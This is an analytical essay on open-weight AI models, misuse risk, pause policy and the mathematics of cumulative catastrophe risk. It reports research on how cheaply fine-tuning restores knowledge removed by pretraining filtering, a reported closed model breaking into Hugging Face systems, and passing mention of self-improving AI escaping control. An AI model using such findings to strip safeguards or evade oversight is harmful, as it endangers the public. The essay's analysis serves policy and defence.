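The nearest thing biology has to a software update is a vaccine, which somebody has to develop, manufacture and persuade people to take. People with no immunity to a virus today will still have none in 2035 unless somebody does that work. Mcmurchie is therefore probably right about biology, but only if defences do not improve. Those defences need not all be medical. If every company that sells synthetic DNA checked its orders properly, a would-be attacker would have trouble getting the material, whichever model had helped with the plan.

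### How far open models trail the frontier

These abilities appear in open-weight models some months after they first appear in hosted models. In Epoch AI's latest figures on cyber attack and defence, from October 2026, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI had reported in May that open models had trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January, a gap about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

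| Evaluator | Published | Ability measured | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber, open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

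These figures don't show a clear trend. AISI saw the gap in cyber skills narrow, but Epoch AI's later estimate is at the top of AISI's range, and the two use different tests. AISI compared the open models only with closed ones released up to February 2026. Two closed models released in April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded, and it warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would match them as quickly. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but well short of the strongest closed American models.

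All these comparisons leave out models that companies use internally but have not released, so open models are further behind the true frontier than the comparisons show. But open models are often cheap to run. AISI tests models on a simulated break-in to a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full-length attempt cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

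AISI treats the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. The lag also limits what one company can achieve by holding back. If a competitor publishes an equally capable model half a year later, the company's restraint has delayed public access to that capability by half a year. A pause that bound only the leading companies would let the others catch up.

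### What governments can still control

A downloaded model still needs hardware to run on, and the largest models need a lot of it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) describes it as by far the largest open-weight model. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, dozens of times what a good home computer has. Most people would have to rent machines to run it, and a government could require the rental companies to know their customers.

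That obstacle is temporary for any given level of ability. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models already run on a personal device. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

Chips are also needed to train the next model. Anthropic wants the United States to stop the smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips into China, arguing that China cannot make enough of its own to build more powerful models than America's. *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (Iaso, 2026) quotes this position in order to attack it. Stopping the smuggling could affect only models that do not exist yet.

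Companies that run open models for paying customers, or that host the files for download, could also refuse to carry a dangerous one. But the people most determined to misuse a model have the best reason to avoid these companies. In a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the researcher Stephen Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation's observation that offenders who make sexual images of children prefer open models because they can run them offline on their own devices, where hardly anyone can detect what they are making.

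Export law has the same weakness. Khawam holds that export controls can still work, but only "at the right chokepoints." The June order took effect because one company controlled all access to the two models, and no company has that control once the weights are published. When the Commerce Department issued a rule in January 2025 to license exports of the most powerful closed models' weights, it exempted published weights because it judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. It dropped the whole rule that May. American law also has little hold over the developers who matter most here, since Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. An article in Just Security argues that export controls may buy time but are unlikely to succeed against innovation that spreads through open releases on every continent. The article is mainly about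 who leads in AI, but its point about spread also applies to safety.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Nobody can add a safeguard to copies already in circulation, so developers have to build protection in before they publish. One way is to make sure the model never learns the dangerous material.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They listed terms typical of research that could help someone make a biological weapon, and found at least two of them in about 8 per cent of the training documents. The stricter filter discarded all of these documents. In the last phase of training, a looser version passed them to a second AI model and discarded only those it classified as dangerous. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

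O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on harmless biological facts that stand in for dangerous ones. The usual multiple-choice test is a poor measure of knowledge, because a model that always picks the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and used a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. On subjects outside biology, they did as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

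Next, the team tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of this, where each step is one round of adjustments to the weights. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million *tokens*, the words and fragments of words that a model reads. But filtering gave no protection when users supplied the information themselves, and the models answered well if a question came with a scientific abstract that contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the abstract could also read it unaided, so the model adds little in such cases.

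The safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* looks less resistant when measured by the cost of undoing it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that this would cost less than $100 for someone who had suitable text and knew how to train a model.

Their own experiment used models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. They trained versions with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. The filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at predicting viral proteins and about as good at predicting the rest, and the difference grew with model size. Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost ability. For the largest model, this cost about $80 and, by the usual rule of thumb, took less than half of 1 per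 cent of the computing power used in the original training. Filtering is particularly weak here because the missing sequences are public.

Other recent results, which use medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in, are more encouraging. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. In their largest models, this slowed the learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the text and also trained the model to be bad at medicine while it learned everything else. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

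Applying that factor of 20 to the $100 estimate gives a price of about $2,000, though this is a loose comparison between different models. That might deter an impulsive individual, but not an organised group. Filtering can make a published model less dangerous, but it does not make publication reversible. It may be more useful for giving different users different versions of a model. Maiwald and colleagues mention a related technique that confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights. The developer can remove that part before publication and keep the complete model for trusted users such as vaccine researchers.

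### The case for openness

Permanence is also a large part of open models' appeal. AISI notes that a company can run one without sending its data to the developer, and build on it knowing that nobody can change or discontinue it. Anthropic's customers had no such assurance in June. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter, argues that open weights keep businesses from being locked in to a single supplier. The argument is sound, although NVIDIA sells the chips that such businesses would need.

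Governments have similar reasons. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, frames the issue as "AI sovereignty," a country's ability to have AI of its own. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, whose author helped compile an index of 50 government-backed language models outside the United States and China, shows how much such efforts rely on published models. Of the 40 projects that disclose how they are building their models, 19 start from an existing open-weight model and another four combine that with building from scratch. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, objects that adopting Chinese open models uncritically only replaces one dependency with another. The new dependency is milder, though, because a Chinese company that withheld future models still could not take back those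 it had already published.

Openness also helps defenders. Some safety research requires direct access to the weights, including work by one of AISI's own teams. Volunteers who maintain widely used software often cannot join the programmes that offer the best closed models for finding flaws, while a well-funded attacker can adapt an open one. In the summer of 2026, a closed OpenAI model broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risk, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and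 a hospital cannot adapt that fast. The incident shows that open models are useful in an emergency, but it is weaker evidence that publishing them helps defenders more than attackers.

In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) defends openness by arguing that the worst danger comes from AI systems that improve themselves until nobody can contain them. Current open models are not capable enough to start this, and the smaller laboratories that use them lack the computing power. To prevent it, danielms proposes stopping frontier development, which doesn't require banning open weights. The writer discloses working for a company that serves open models, but the argument can be judged without that. It is a good reason to tackle frontier development first if governments can do only one thing. But it doesn't show that publishing weights is safe, because a terrorist doesn't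 need self-improving AI. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) reports that leading developers and government testers now treat a major AI-assisted attack as a credible possibility.

### Publication as an irreversible choice

Even the industry letter concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are published. Publication is therefore irreversible in the sense used here, and a policy of deferring irreversible choices would cover it. A developer that waits a year still has the option to publish.

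Such a policy would be a form of selective restraint, since companies could go on developing models and offering them as hosted services. It would restrict open models more than closed ones, which some people consider unfair. Anthropic says it has never sought a ban on open weights and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Iaso replies that this amounts to a ban. The complaint has some merit, and Anthropic, which sells hosted models, would gain from such a rule. But the unequal treatment follows from the fact that only hosted models can be switched off. A hosted model that fails a test can still be released behind stronger filters, while an open one has to stay unpublished until its developer has made it safer.

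Waiting also hurts researchers, small companies and countries without models of their own. It is hard to justify when published models can already do everything dangerous that the new model can, because keeping the new one private would protect nobody. The case for waiting is strongest when a model would give the public a dangerous ability for the first time, especially in biology, where defences are slow to build. The case also depends on several companies in at least two countries holding back together. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that each developer currently decides alone, without shared standards.

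## What does the mathematics of survival say about standing still?

Published weights, public genomes and stored plutonium carry some chance of disaster every year they exist. A pause that leaves them in place therefore carries a cumulative risk, which depends on how long the pause lasts and whether the yearly chance rises or falls in the meantime. The formula for this risk gives very different results for a pause of a few decades and a pause without end.

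### Adding up the hazard

If the hazard rate stays at 0.2 per cent a year, the world has a 99.8 per cent chance of surviving one year. Its chance of surviving two is 0.998 × 0.998, because it must survive the first year to reach the second. Its chance of surviving fifty is about 90.5 per cent.

If the hazard changes over time, write δ(t) for its value at time t and S(t) for the probability that the world has survived until then. Over a very short interval dt, S shrinks by the fraction δ(t)dt, so dS/dt = −δ(t)S. Starting from S = 1, the solution after T years is

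S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ δ(t) dt)

The integral is the *cumulative risk*, the area under a graph of the hazard. It isn't a probability, so it can be greater than 1. A cumulative risk of 0.1 leaves a 90 per cent chance of survival, 1 leaves 37 per cent and 5 leaves less than 1 per cent.

The chance of surviving for ever is above zero only if the total area under the hazard curve is finite, so the hazard must fall towards zero fast enough to keep it finite. A hazard of 0.2 per cent a year that halved every century would add up to about 0.29 over all time, leaving a 75 per cent chance of survival. If it stayed at 0.2 per cent, the chance of surviving MacAskill's 10,000 years of reflection would be about two in a billion. A 90 per cent chance would require a yearly hazard of about one in 95,000.

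### Why permanent stagnation gives zero

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply this formula to technology as a whole. In their simplest model, the hazard δ(A) depends only on the level of technology, A. Each level includes dangerous abilities, such as engineering pathogens, and protective ones, such as making vaccines. The hazard can rise or fall as technology advances, but it is never zero.

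They then add up the risk by level of technology instead of by year. If technology is advancing at speed Ȧ, it takes 1/Ȧ years to advance by one unit, so the cumulative risk is

∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

Each level adds to the total risk its yearly hazard multiplied by the number of years the world spends there. Imagine three levels with yearly hazards of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.05 per cent. A world that spends fifty years at each accumulates a risk of 0.225 and has an 80 per cent chance of getting through all three. A world that moves twice as fast accumulates half as much risk and has an 89 per cent chance. The faster world reaches the dangerous middle level sooner, which may look reckless at the time, but it spends twenty-five years there instead of fifty.

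This is the formal version of Aschenbrenner's case for speed. It works only if the total risk is finite to begin with. If the hazard never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain in the long run, and a temporary acceleration makes no difference.

Permanent stagnation holds A constant, and with it the hazard. Any constant hazard above zero, however small, accumulates without limit over time, so the chance of surviving for ever is zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this by imagining a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the rest of the past century again. If such shocks kept resetting the world, one of the repeats would presumably end in disaster.

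The proof depends on the assumption that only technology can change the hazard, so it does not cover a society that stops inventing but keeps dismantling warheads.

### What safety spending adds

In their next model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let people buy safety. A planner decides what fraction of potential consumption, x, people actually consume, and gives up the rest to reduce risk, for example by paying for pandemic detection or banning a profitable but dangerous process. The hazard is

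δ = c × A^α × x^β

where c, α and β are positive constants. Technology always makes the world more dangerous unless people give up more for safety. Because β is larger than α, a society that kept its consumption fixed and spent all further growth on safety could bring the hazard down.

At first people are poor and value extra consumption highly, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and have more to lose, so the planner spends a growing share on safety and the hazard eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that some economists have proposed for pollution.

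Survival is possible in this model even if the planner cares little about the distant future, but only if each doubling of consumption adds less to wellbeing than the one before it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the economic evidence supports this condition.

In their simulation, today's hazard is 0.1 per cent a year and technology grows by 2 per cent a year. The chance of surviving for good is about 65 per cent. The hazard starts to fall about 25 years from now, but its eventual decline is slow, at roughly 0.4 per cent a year. A permanent slowdown in growth could therefore be fatal even if growth never stopped. With these settings, survival would be impossible if technology grew only in proportion to the fourth power of time, which is slower in the long run than any constant percentage rate.

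Trammell and Aschenbrenner's striking result about stagnation depends on the stagnation lasting for ever. A short pause hardly matters in this simulation. They calculate that leaping ten years ahead would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, standing still for ten years at today's hazard would lower it by about 0.6 points.

### When danger and protection move separately

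All these results assume that technology speeds up or slows down as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how much depends on this assumption with a counterexample in which the hazard is δ = A·x, where A is the danger that technology creates and x now stands for the share of that danger that protection fails to stop. The danger grows as A = (1+t)^k. Protection improves with time whatever happens to A, so that x = (1+t)^−2.

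The hazard is then (1+t)^(k−2). The area under it is 1/(1−k) if k is less than 1, and infinite otherwise. Speeding up the dangerous technology enough to raise k from below 1 to above 1 therefore reduces the chance of survival from a positive value to zero.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the example only to show that acceleration can be harmful. The following table, which is not theirs, extends the example to give a simple picture of selective restraint.

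| What society does | Danger, A | Share that protection fails to stop, x | Cumulative risk | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezes both | 1 | 1 | Infinite | 0 |
| Freezes the danger and keeps improving protection | 1 | (1+t)^−2 | 1 | 37% |
| Slows the danger (k = 0.5) and keeps improving protection | (1+t)^0.5 | (1+t)^−2 | 2 | 14% |
| Lets the danger grow quickly (k = 1 or more) | (1+t)^k | (1+t)^−2 | Infinite | 0 |

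The scale is arbitrary, since the example starts with a hazard of 1 per unit of time and doesn't specify the unit. If the starting hazard were a tenth as large, the two middle rows would be 90 and 82 per cent. The zeros would stay zero, because the cumulative hazard in those rows would still be infinite.

The table may overstate the benefit of selective restraint, because it is calculated as if freezing the dangerous work did nothing to slow the protective work. Both may need the same laboratories and discoveries. If the freeze slowed protection so that x fell only as (1+t)^−1.5, the cumulative risk would be 2 instead of 1, the same as if the danger grew with k = 0.5. If x fell only as (1+t)^−1, survival would again be impossible. Selective restraint therefore has to keep defence improving fast enough, and exempting defence from the pause may not achieve that.

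### A pause that ends

A pause of limited length always leaves some chance of survival, so the useful question is how much risk builds up before it ends. The figures below start from a hazard of 0.2 per cent a year. That hazard and the 3 per cent rates of change are illustrative, since nobody has measured either.

| Length of pause | Hazard falls 3% a year | Hazard stays level | Hazard rises 3% a year |
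|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| 50 years | 5% | 9.5% | 21% |
| 200 years | 6.4% | 33% | Almost certain |

For the rising hazard, the cumulative risk over fifty years is 0.002 × (e^1.5 − 1)/0.03, or about 0.23. Under the formula, this is a 21 per cent chance of catastrophe. By year fifty, the yearly hazard is about 0.9 per cent.

The rising column represents a pause in which existing capabilities keep spreading and nobody improves the defences. The falling column could represent selective restraint, or a general slowdown in which governments make good use of the tools they already have. Over ten years the two columns show similar risks. Over fifty years the risk is four times as high in the rising column, so whether defence keeps improving matters far more in a long pause than in a short one. The 200-year figure for a rising hazard is unrealistic, because people would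 surely react before the hazard reached 80 per cent a year.

None of these percentages measures the harm done by pausing, since a world that carried on would face dangers in those years too.

The results depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses Ord's estimate that nuclear war has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century. At that rate, fifty years would add a risk of only 0.05 per cent. A hazard of 0.2 per cent a year is easier to believe if it includes disasters that kill much of humanity but leave the survivors able to recover.

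### Will the hazard ever fall?

The case for moving quickly through danger assumes that safety will follow. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts this in *High risk, low reward*. People who think existential risk is high now usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that they give few details, and that the familiar kinds of progress look too weak. For example, if all countries began to act as one, a country with 5 per cent of the world's population would have twenty times as many people to protect. For China and India, which each have over 15 per cent, the increase would be less than sevenfold. Large countries might therefore care up to twenty times as much about preventing extinction, but Thorstad thinks this would reduce the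 risk by far less than is needed.

Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for a safer future, but he objects to Aschenbrenner's 2020 version on several grounds. In that version, consumption drives the risk, whereas the dangers that worry most people, such as engineered pandemics and rogue AI, come from technology. Spending more does not always make people safer. A system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards Earth, and Ord himself thinks developing such a system would be a bad idea. Governments also underspend on protection, because most of the benefit goes to other countries and to people not yet born.

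Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their 2024 model answers the criticism of the earlier draft, and it does make technology the source of the hazard. The point about underspending is harder to answer. They concede that bad policy could reduce or even reverse their result, and they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do far too little about these risks, even by ordinary cost-benefit standards.

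If Thorstad is right, the case against stagnation weakens as well. When the hazard never falls, the chance of surviving for ever is zero with or without a pause, so a pause can change only how long civilisation lasts. A world that stood still at an annual risk of 0.1 per cent would last 1,000 years on average, while one that advanced to a permanent 1 per cent would last about 100. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy in this way.

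*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models one such world, in which advanced AI runs the economy and nobody acts to reduce the risk. The hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, so faster growth makes each year more dangerous. Anyone who expects this future has a good reason to stop early. However, Thorstad leaves open the possibility that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period.

### The step that a pause avoids

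Standing still also avoids step risks, the dangers of creating something new. Trammell and Aschenbrenner include these by multiplying the hazard by Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of progress and ζ (zeta) determines how strongly that speed affects the hazard. If all risk is of this kind, the hazard is zero when progress stops, so permanent stagnation is the safest path.

The effect of slowing down without stopping depends on ζ. If ζ is 1, the risk from each discovery doesn't depend on when it is made, so going slowly only spreads the same total risk over more years. If ζ is 2, several discoveries at once are more dangerous than the same discoveries one after another, and halving the speed halves the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave open which value is realistic.

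Most real situations combine both kinds of risk. In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero if any risky technology already exists. The reason, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), is that permanent stagnation can lower step risk, but any remaining state risk accumulates forever. Their conclusion is about growth over the whole future, so it doesn't show that a temporary pause is a mistake.

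A temporary pause helps only if the postponed step becomes safer in the meantime. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives a rough guess that building superintelligence in 2022 would have carried a 50 per cent existential risk, and that each further year of safety research would reduce this by about one percentage point. Ord's figure for nuclear war is about 0.001 per cent a year, so on these numbers waiting is clearly worthwhile. A stronger reason to hurry, according to the paper, is the danger from other new technologies, especially synthetic biology, which a well-behaved superintelligence might help to control. A general slowdown would delay many of those technologies too.

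The illustrative fifty-year pause is harder to justify. Suppose that taking some step today carries a 20 per cent risk, and that success would remove all other dangers. Going ahead gives an 80 per cent chance of survival. To match that, a world that waited fifty years would have to cut the risk of the step to about 16 per cent if the background hazard was falling, or 12 per cent if it was level. If the hazard was rising, waiting would be worse even if it made the step perfectly safe, because the world would have only a 79 per cent chance of surviving the wait.

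*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) combines these pieces in a model of restraint on AI. During a pause, the step hazard stops. The state hazard of existing systems continues, but it falls as safety researchers learn more. Without any pacing, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent, with half of the hazard coming from each source. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36 per cent of what it would have been. These figures are assumptions, and the second looks very generous, but the model has the structure of selective restraint. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a similar model to calculate how much each month of pausing reduces the hazard. The reduction depends on how much of the work during the pause goes into safety, and a pause can leave the hazard unchanged or increase it.

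### How long to wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate the best length of delay for one particular step, the launch of superintelligence. He takes a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Launching superintelligence might kill them all, but success would cure ageing and disease. A longer delay makes the launch safer, but more people die of ordinary causes before it happens.

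In the basic model, the delay that gives people now alive the most years of life is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The death rate is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1 in 40 a year, which gives people an average of 40 more years to live, and m₁ at 1 in 1,400, roughly the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. With a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a best delay of about nine years. If m₀ doubles, the best delay drops to about four years.

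Bostrom also considers a more detailed model in which the death rate doubles only once the technology for superintelligence is ready. This could happen if almost-superintelligent systems helped people make biological weapons or set off a major war. The best pause is again shorter, but Bostrom calls the effect "fairly modest." In this model, safety research progresses fastest soon after the technology is ready, so even a short pause captures most of the benefit.

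These delays are short largely because ageing and disease kill far more people in a typical year than catastrophe would on average, at any plausible level of risk. Bostrom leaves the impersonal view, which also counts future generations, for later work.

A version of the formula that counts only the survival of civilisation gives much longer delays. It replaces the death rate with a catastrophe hazard of 0.2 per cent a year and assumes that a successful launch ends the danger. With the same starting risk and the same safety progress, the best delay is about 31 years. This calculation isn't Bostrom's, and it probably favours waiting too much, because safety research is unlikely to keep up the same pace for three decades. But as in his, greater background danger shortens the best delay, to about 25 years if the hazard doubles to 0.4 per cent.

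All these delays depend on safety research continuing. If a general slowdown stopped that research too, r would be zero. The step would be just as dangerous after the wait as before it, and the world would have lived with the background hazard in the meantime.

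## Would the balance between attack and defence hold still if development stopped?

During a pause, attackers would keep copying existing tools and defenders would keep installing existing protections. Whether the hazard rate rises or falls depends largely on which side is faster.

### Three rates

Three rates affect the balance. *Discovery* is how fast researchers find new methods of attack or defence. *Diffusion* is how fast existing dangerous methods reach more people. *Installation* is how fast people put existing defences to use, as when a hospital updates its software or a bank replaces its old encryption. A ban on frontier research would stop much of the discovery. It would slow diffusion less, because tools that are already public would keep spreading, and it need not slow installation.

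Suppose the danger from a single method of attack is proportional to the number of groups able to use it multiplied by the share of targets still unprotected. Suppose also that discovery has stopped, every target starts out unprotected, and the number of groups doubles each year. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the danger depends on installing protection.

| What defenders do | Groups able to attack after three years | Targets still unprotected | Danger compared with the start |
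|---|---|---|---|
| Protect a third of the remaining targets each year | 8 times as many | 30% | 2.4 times |
| Protect two-thirds of the remaining targets each year | 8 times as many | 4% | 0.3 times |

Without the pause, researchers would keep finding new attacks, each of which would start another race of this kind, but they would also find new defences. A pause on discovery is therefore most attractive when good defences exist and only need installing, and least attractive when an attack is spreading and the available defences are poor, because it would block research that might improve them.

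The arithmetic is crude and omits two things that have opposite effects. The number of people with the method cannot keep doubling, because eventually everyone who wants it has it, and installation of the defence can then catch up. But the last unprotected targets will tend to be the poorest organisations, such as small hospitals and water companies, and attackers can look for them.

### Falling costs and the adaptation buffer

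Much of the diffusion in AI comes from falling costs. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of more efficient training. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance takes less computing power every year, so more developers can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a developer with a fixed budget reaches a higher level every year. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had already described the same two effects for training data.

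Suppose that efficiency doubles every year, and that a dangerous ability first appears in a model that costs $100 million to train. A year later $50 million is enough, and after five years about $3 million. By then, the company that trained the first model can spend another $100 million and get a model that would originally have cost $3.2 billion. This is why Pilz, Heim and Brown expect the largest investor to reach a new ability first, and to be well ahead of it by the time a developer with a moderate budget arrives.

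That lead is useful to defenders because the company in front can find out what the ability does and warn others. A badly designed pause could remove it. If governments capped the size of training runs but left efficiency research alone, the leaders would stop near the cap while everyone else kept approaching it for less money. The cap would hold back the performance effect but not the access effect. But the followers would be catching up with abilities the leaders had already had time to study, and no new ones would be appearing ahead of them. Whether this would leave defenders better off again depends on which defences people install during the pause.

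Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, bases a strategy on the same lead. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) distinguishes a frontier target, such as keeping track of the most capable models, from a fixed-capability target, such as stopping novices from hacking a power grid. A government can pursue the frontier target by watching a few huge computing centres. The fixed-capability target gets harder every year because the required computing power keeps shrinking. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with enough garden soil.

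Toner therefore wants governments to treat the delay before an ability becomes widely available as an *adaptation buffer*. The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when bad actors can get it. Defenders should use it for things like training the operators of power and water systems, building the newest models into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a large attack. Keeping the most capable new models private for a while lengthens the buffer, as does forecasting the danger earlier.

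*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also argues for reducing the harm that a given level of diffusion would cause. It argues that controls on who develops AI become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that they hinder beneficial uses.

Pausing frontier training would not lengthen a buffer that has already begun, because the buffer ends when the capability spreads, but delaying the publication of model weights would. Open-weight models lag the frontier by about half a year, which is long enough to repair a website but hardly long enough to replace the control equipment in a power station. Toner admits that a buffer may be too short, or that somebody may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The strategy also doesn't address AI systems that escape human control, and Toner doesn't claim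 that it does.

### When more effort helps the attacker

The balance can move even if both sides have the same tools and work equally hard. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws to examine how an attacker's chance of success changes as both sides invest more. In both models, growing investment favours the attacker while the level is low and the defender once it is high enough, a pattern the paper calls *OD-scaling*, for offence and then defence.

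A small example shows how this can happen in software. Suppose that a program has ten hidden flaws, and that the attacker and the defender each have the same chance, p, of finding any one of them. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has missed it, which for each flaw has a probability of p × (1 − p). The chance that the attacker ends up with at least one usable flaw is then

1 − [1 − p(1 − p)]¹⁰

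Now suppose the defender writes a fix for every flaw it finds, but the owner of the target computer installs only nine fixes in ten. The probability for each flaw becomes p × (1 − 0.9p). The figures below follow from these two formulas and are not Garfinkel and Dafoe's.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker succeeds if the owner installs every fix | Attacker succeeds if the owner installs nine in ten |
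|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 39% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% |
| 95% | 39% | 77% |
| 99% | 9% | 68% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 65% |

At 5 per cent, neither side finds much. At 50 per cent, the attacker finds about five flaws, and the defender has usually missed some of them. At 99.9 per cent, the defender has found almost every flaw, which leaves the attacker almost nothing to use. But that last improvement helps very little if an owner skips one fix in ten, because once searching is good, the result depends on whether owners install the fixes.

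If better tools for finding flaws stopped arriving when p was about 50 per cent, the world would have stopped at the worst possible point, whereas stopping at 5 per cent would have avoided the dangerous middle. But a ban on new tools would not keep p constant, because people could keep searching with the old ones and would find more flaws the longer they searched. The example also leaves out the new flaws in code that programmers would presumably keep writing during a pause on frontier AI.

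Epoch AI's Firefox test, in which the repairs were already public, suggests that installation is a bottleneck. A published repair can show an attacker where the flaw was, so it is useful to both sides until people install it. A pause on new models would not solve this problem, since anyone can already download the model that Epoch AI used. Faster updates would help, but an update can stop a machine from working, so careful operators test it first, and attackers can use that time.

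### What AI found in cryptography

At the end of 2026, all three rates were visible in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them.

*Public-key cryptography* lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over an open line. It depends on problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. The widely used RSA system, for example, depends on the difficulty of finding which two prime numbers were multiplied to produce a very large number. A large enough quantum computer could solve several of these problems, although nobody has built one yet. NIST, the American standards agency, therefore published *post-quantum* standards based on different mathematics in 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and it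 is very hard to work out which grid point is nearest to a given position.

On 16 November, Anthropic shared AI-assisted results about lattices with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers. It published them on 30 November. The most prominent result is a new way for a quantum computer to attack certain *structured* lattices, whose repeating pattern makes encryption more efficient but also gives an attacker something to exploit. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack takes *quasi-polynomial* time, which for the simplest cases means roughly n^(log n) steps, where n measures the size of the problem. With constants ignored and logarithms taken to base 2, doubling n from 1,000 to 2,000 multiplies the work by about two million. If the attack took exponential time, or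 2ⁿ steps, the same doubling would multiply the work by a number with more than 300 digits.

This does not currently break anything in practice. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of the two standards, vastly more than the best earlier attacks, which are already infeasible. The improvement appears as n grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding components. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, an explainer from the security company Trail of Bits, likewise concludes that lattice-based cryptography remains unbroken.

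But CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, and does not know whether the improvements will reach the systems people use. Anthropic says it is somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run.

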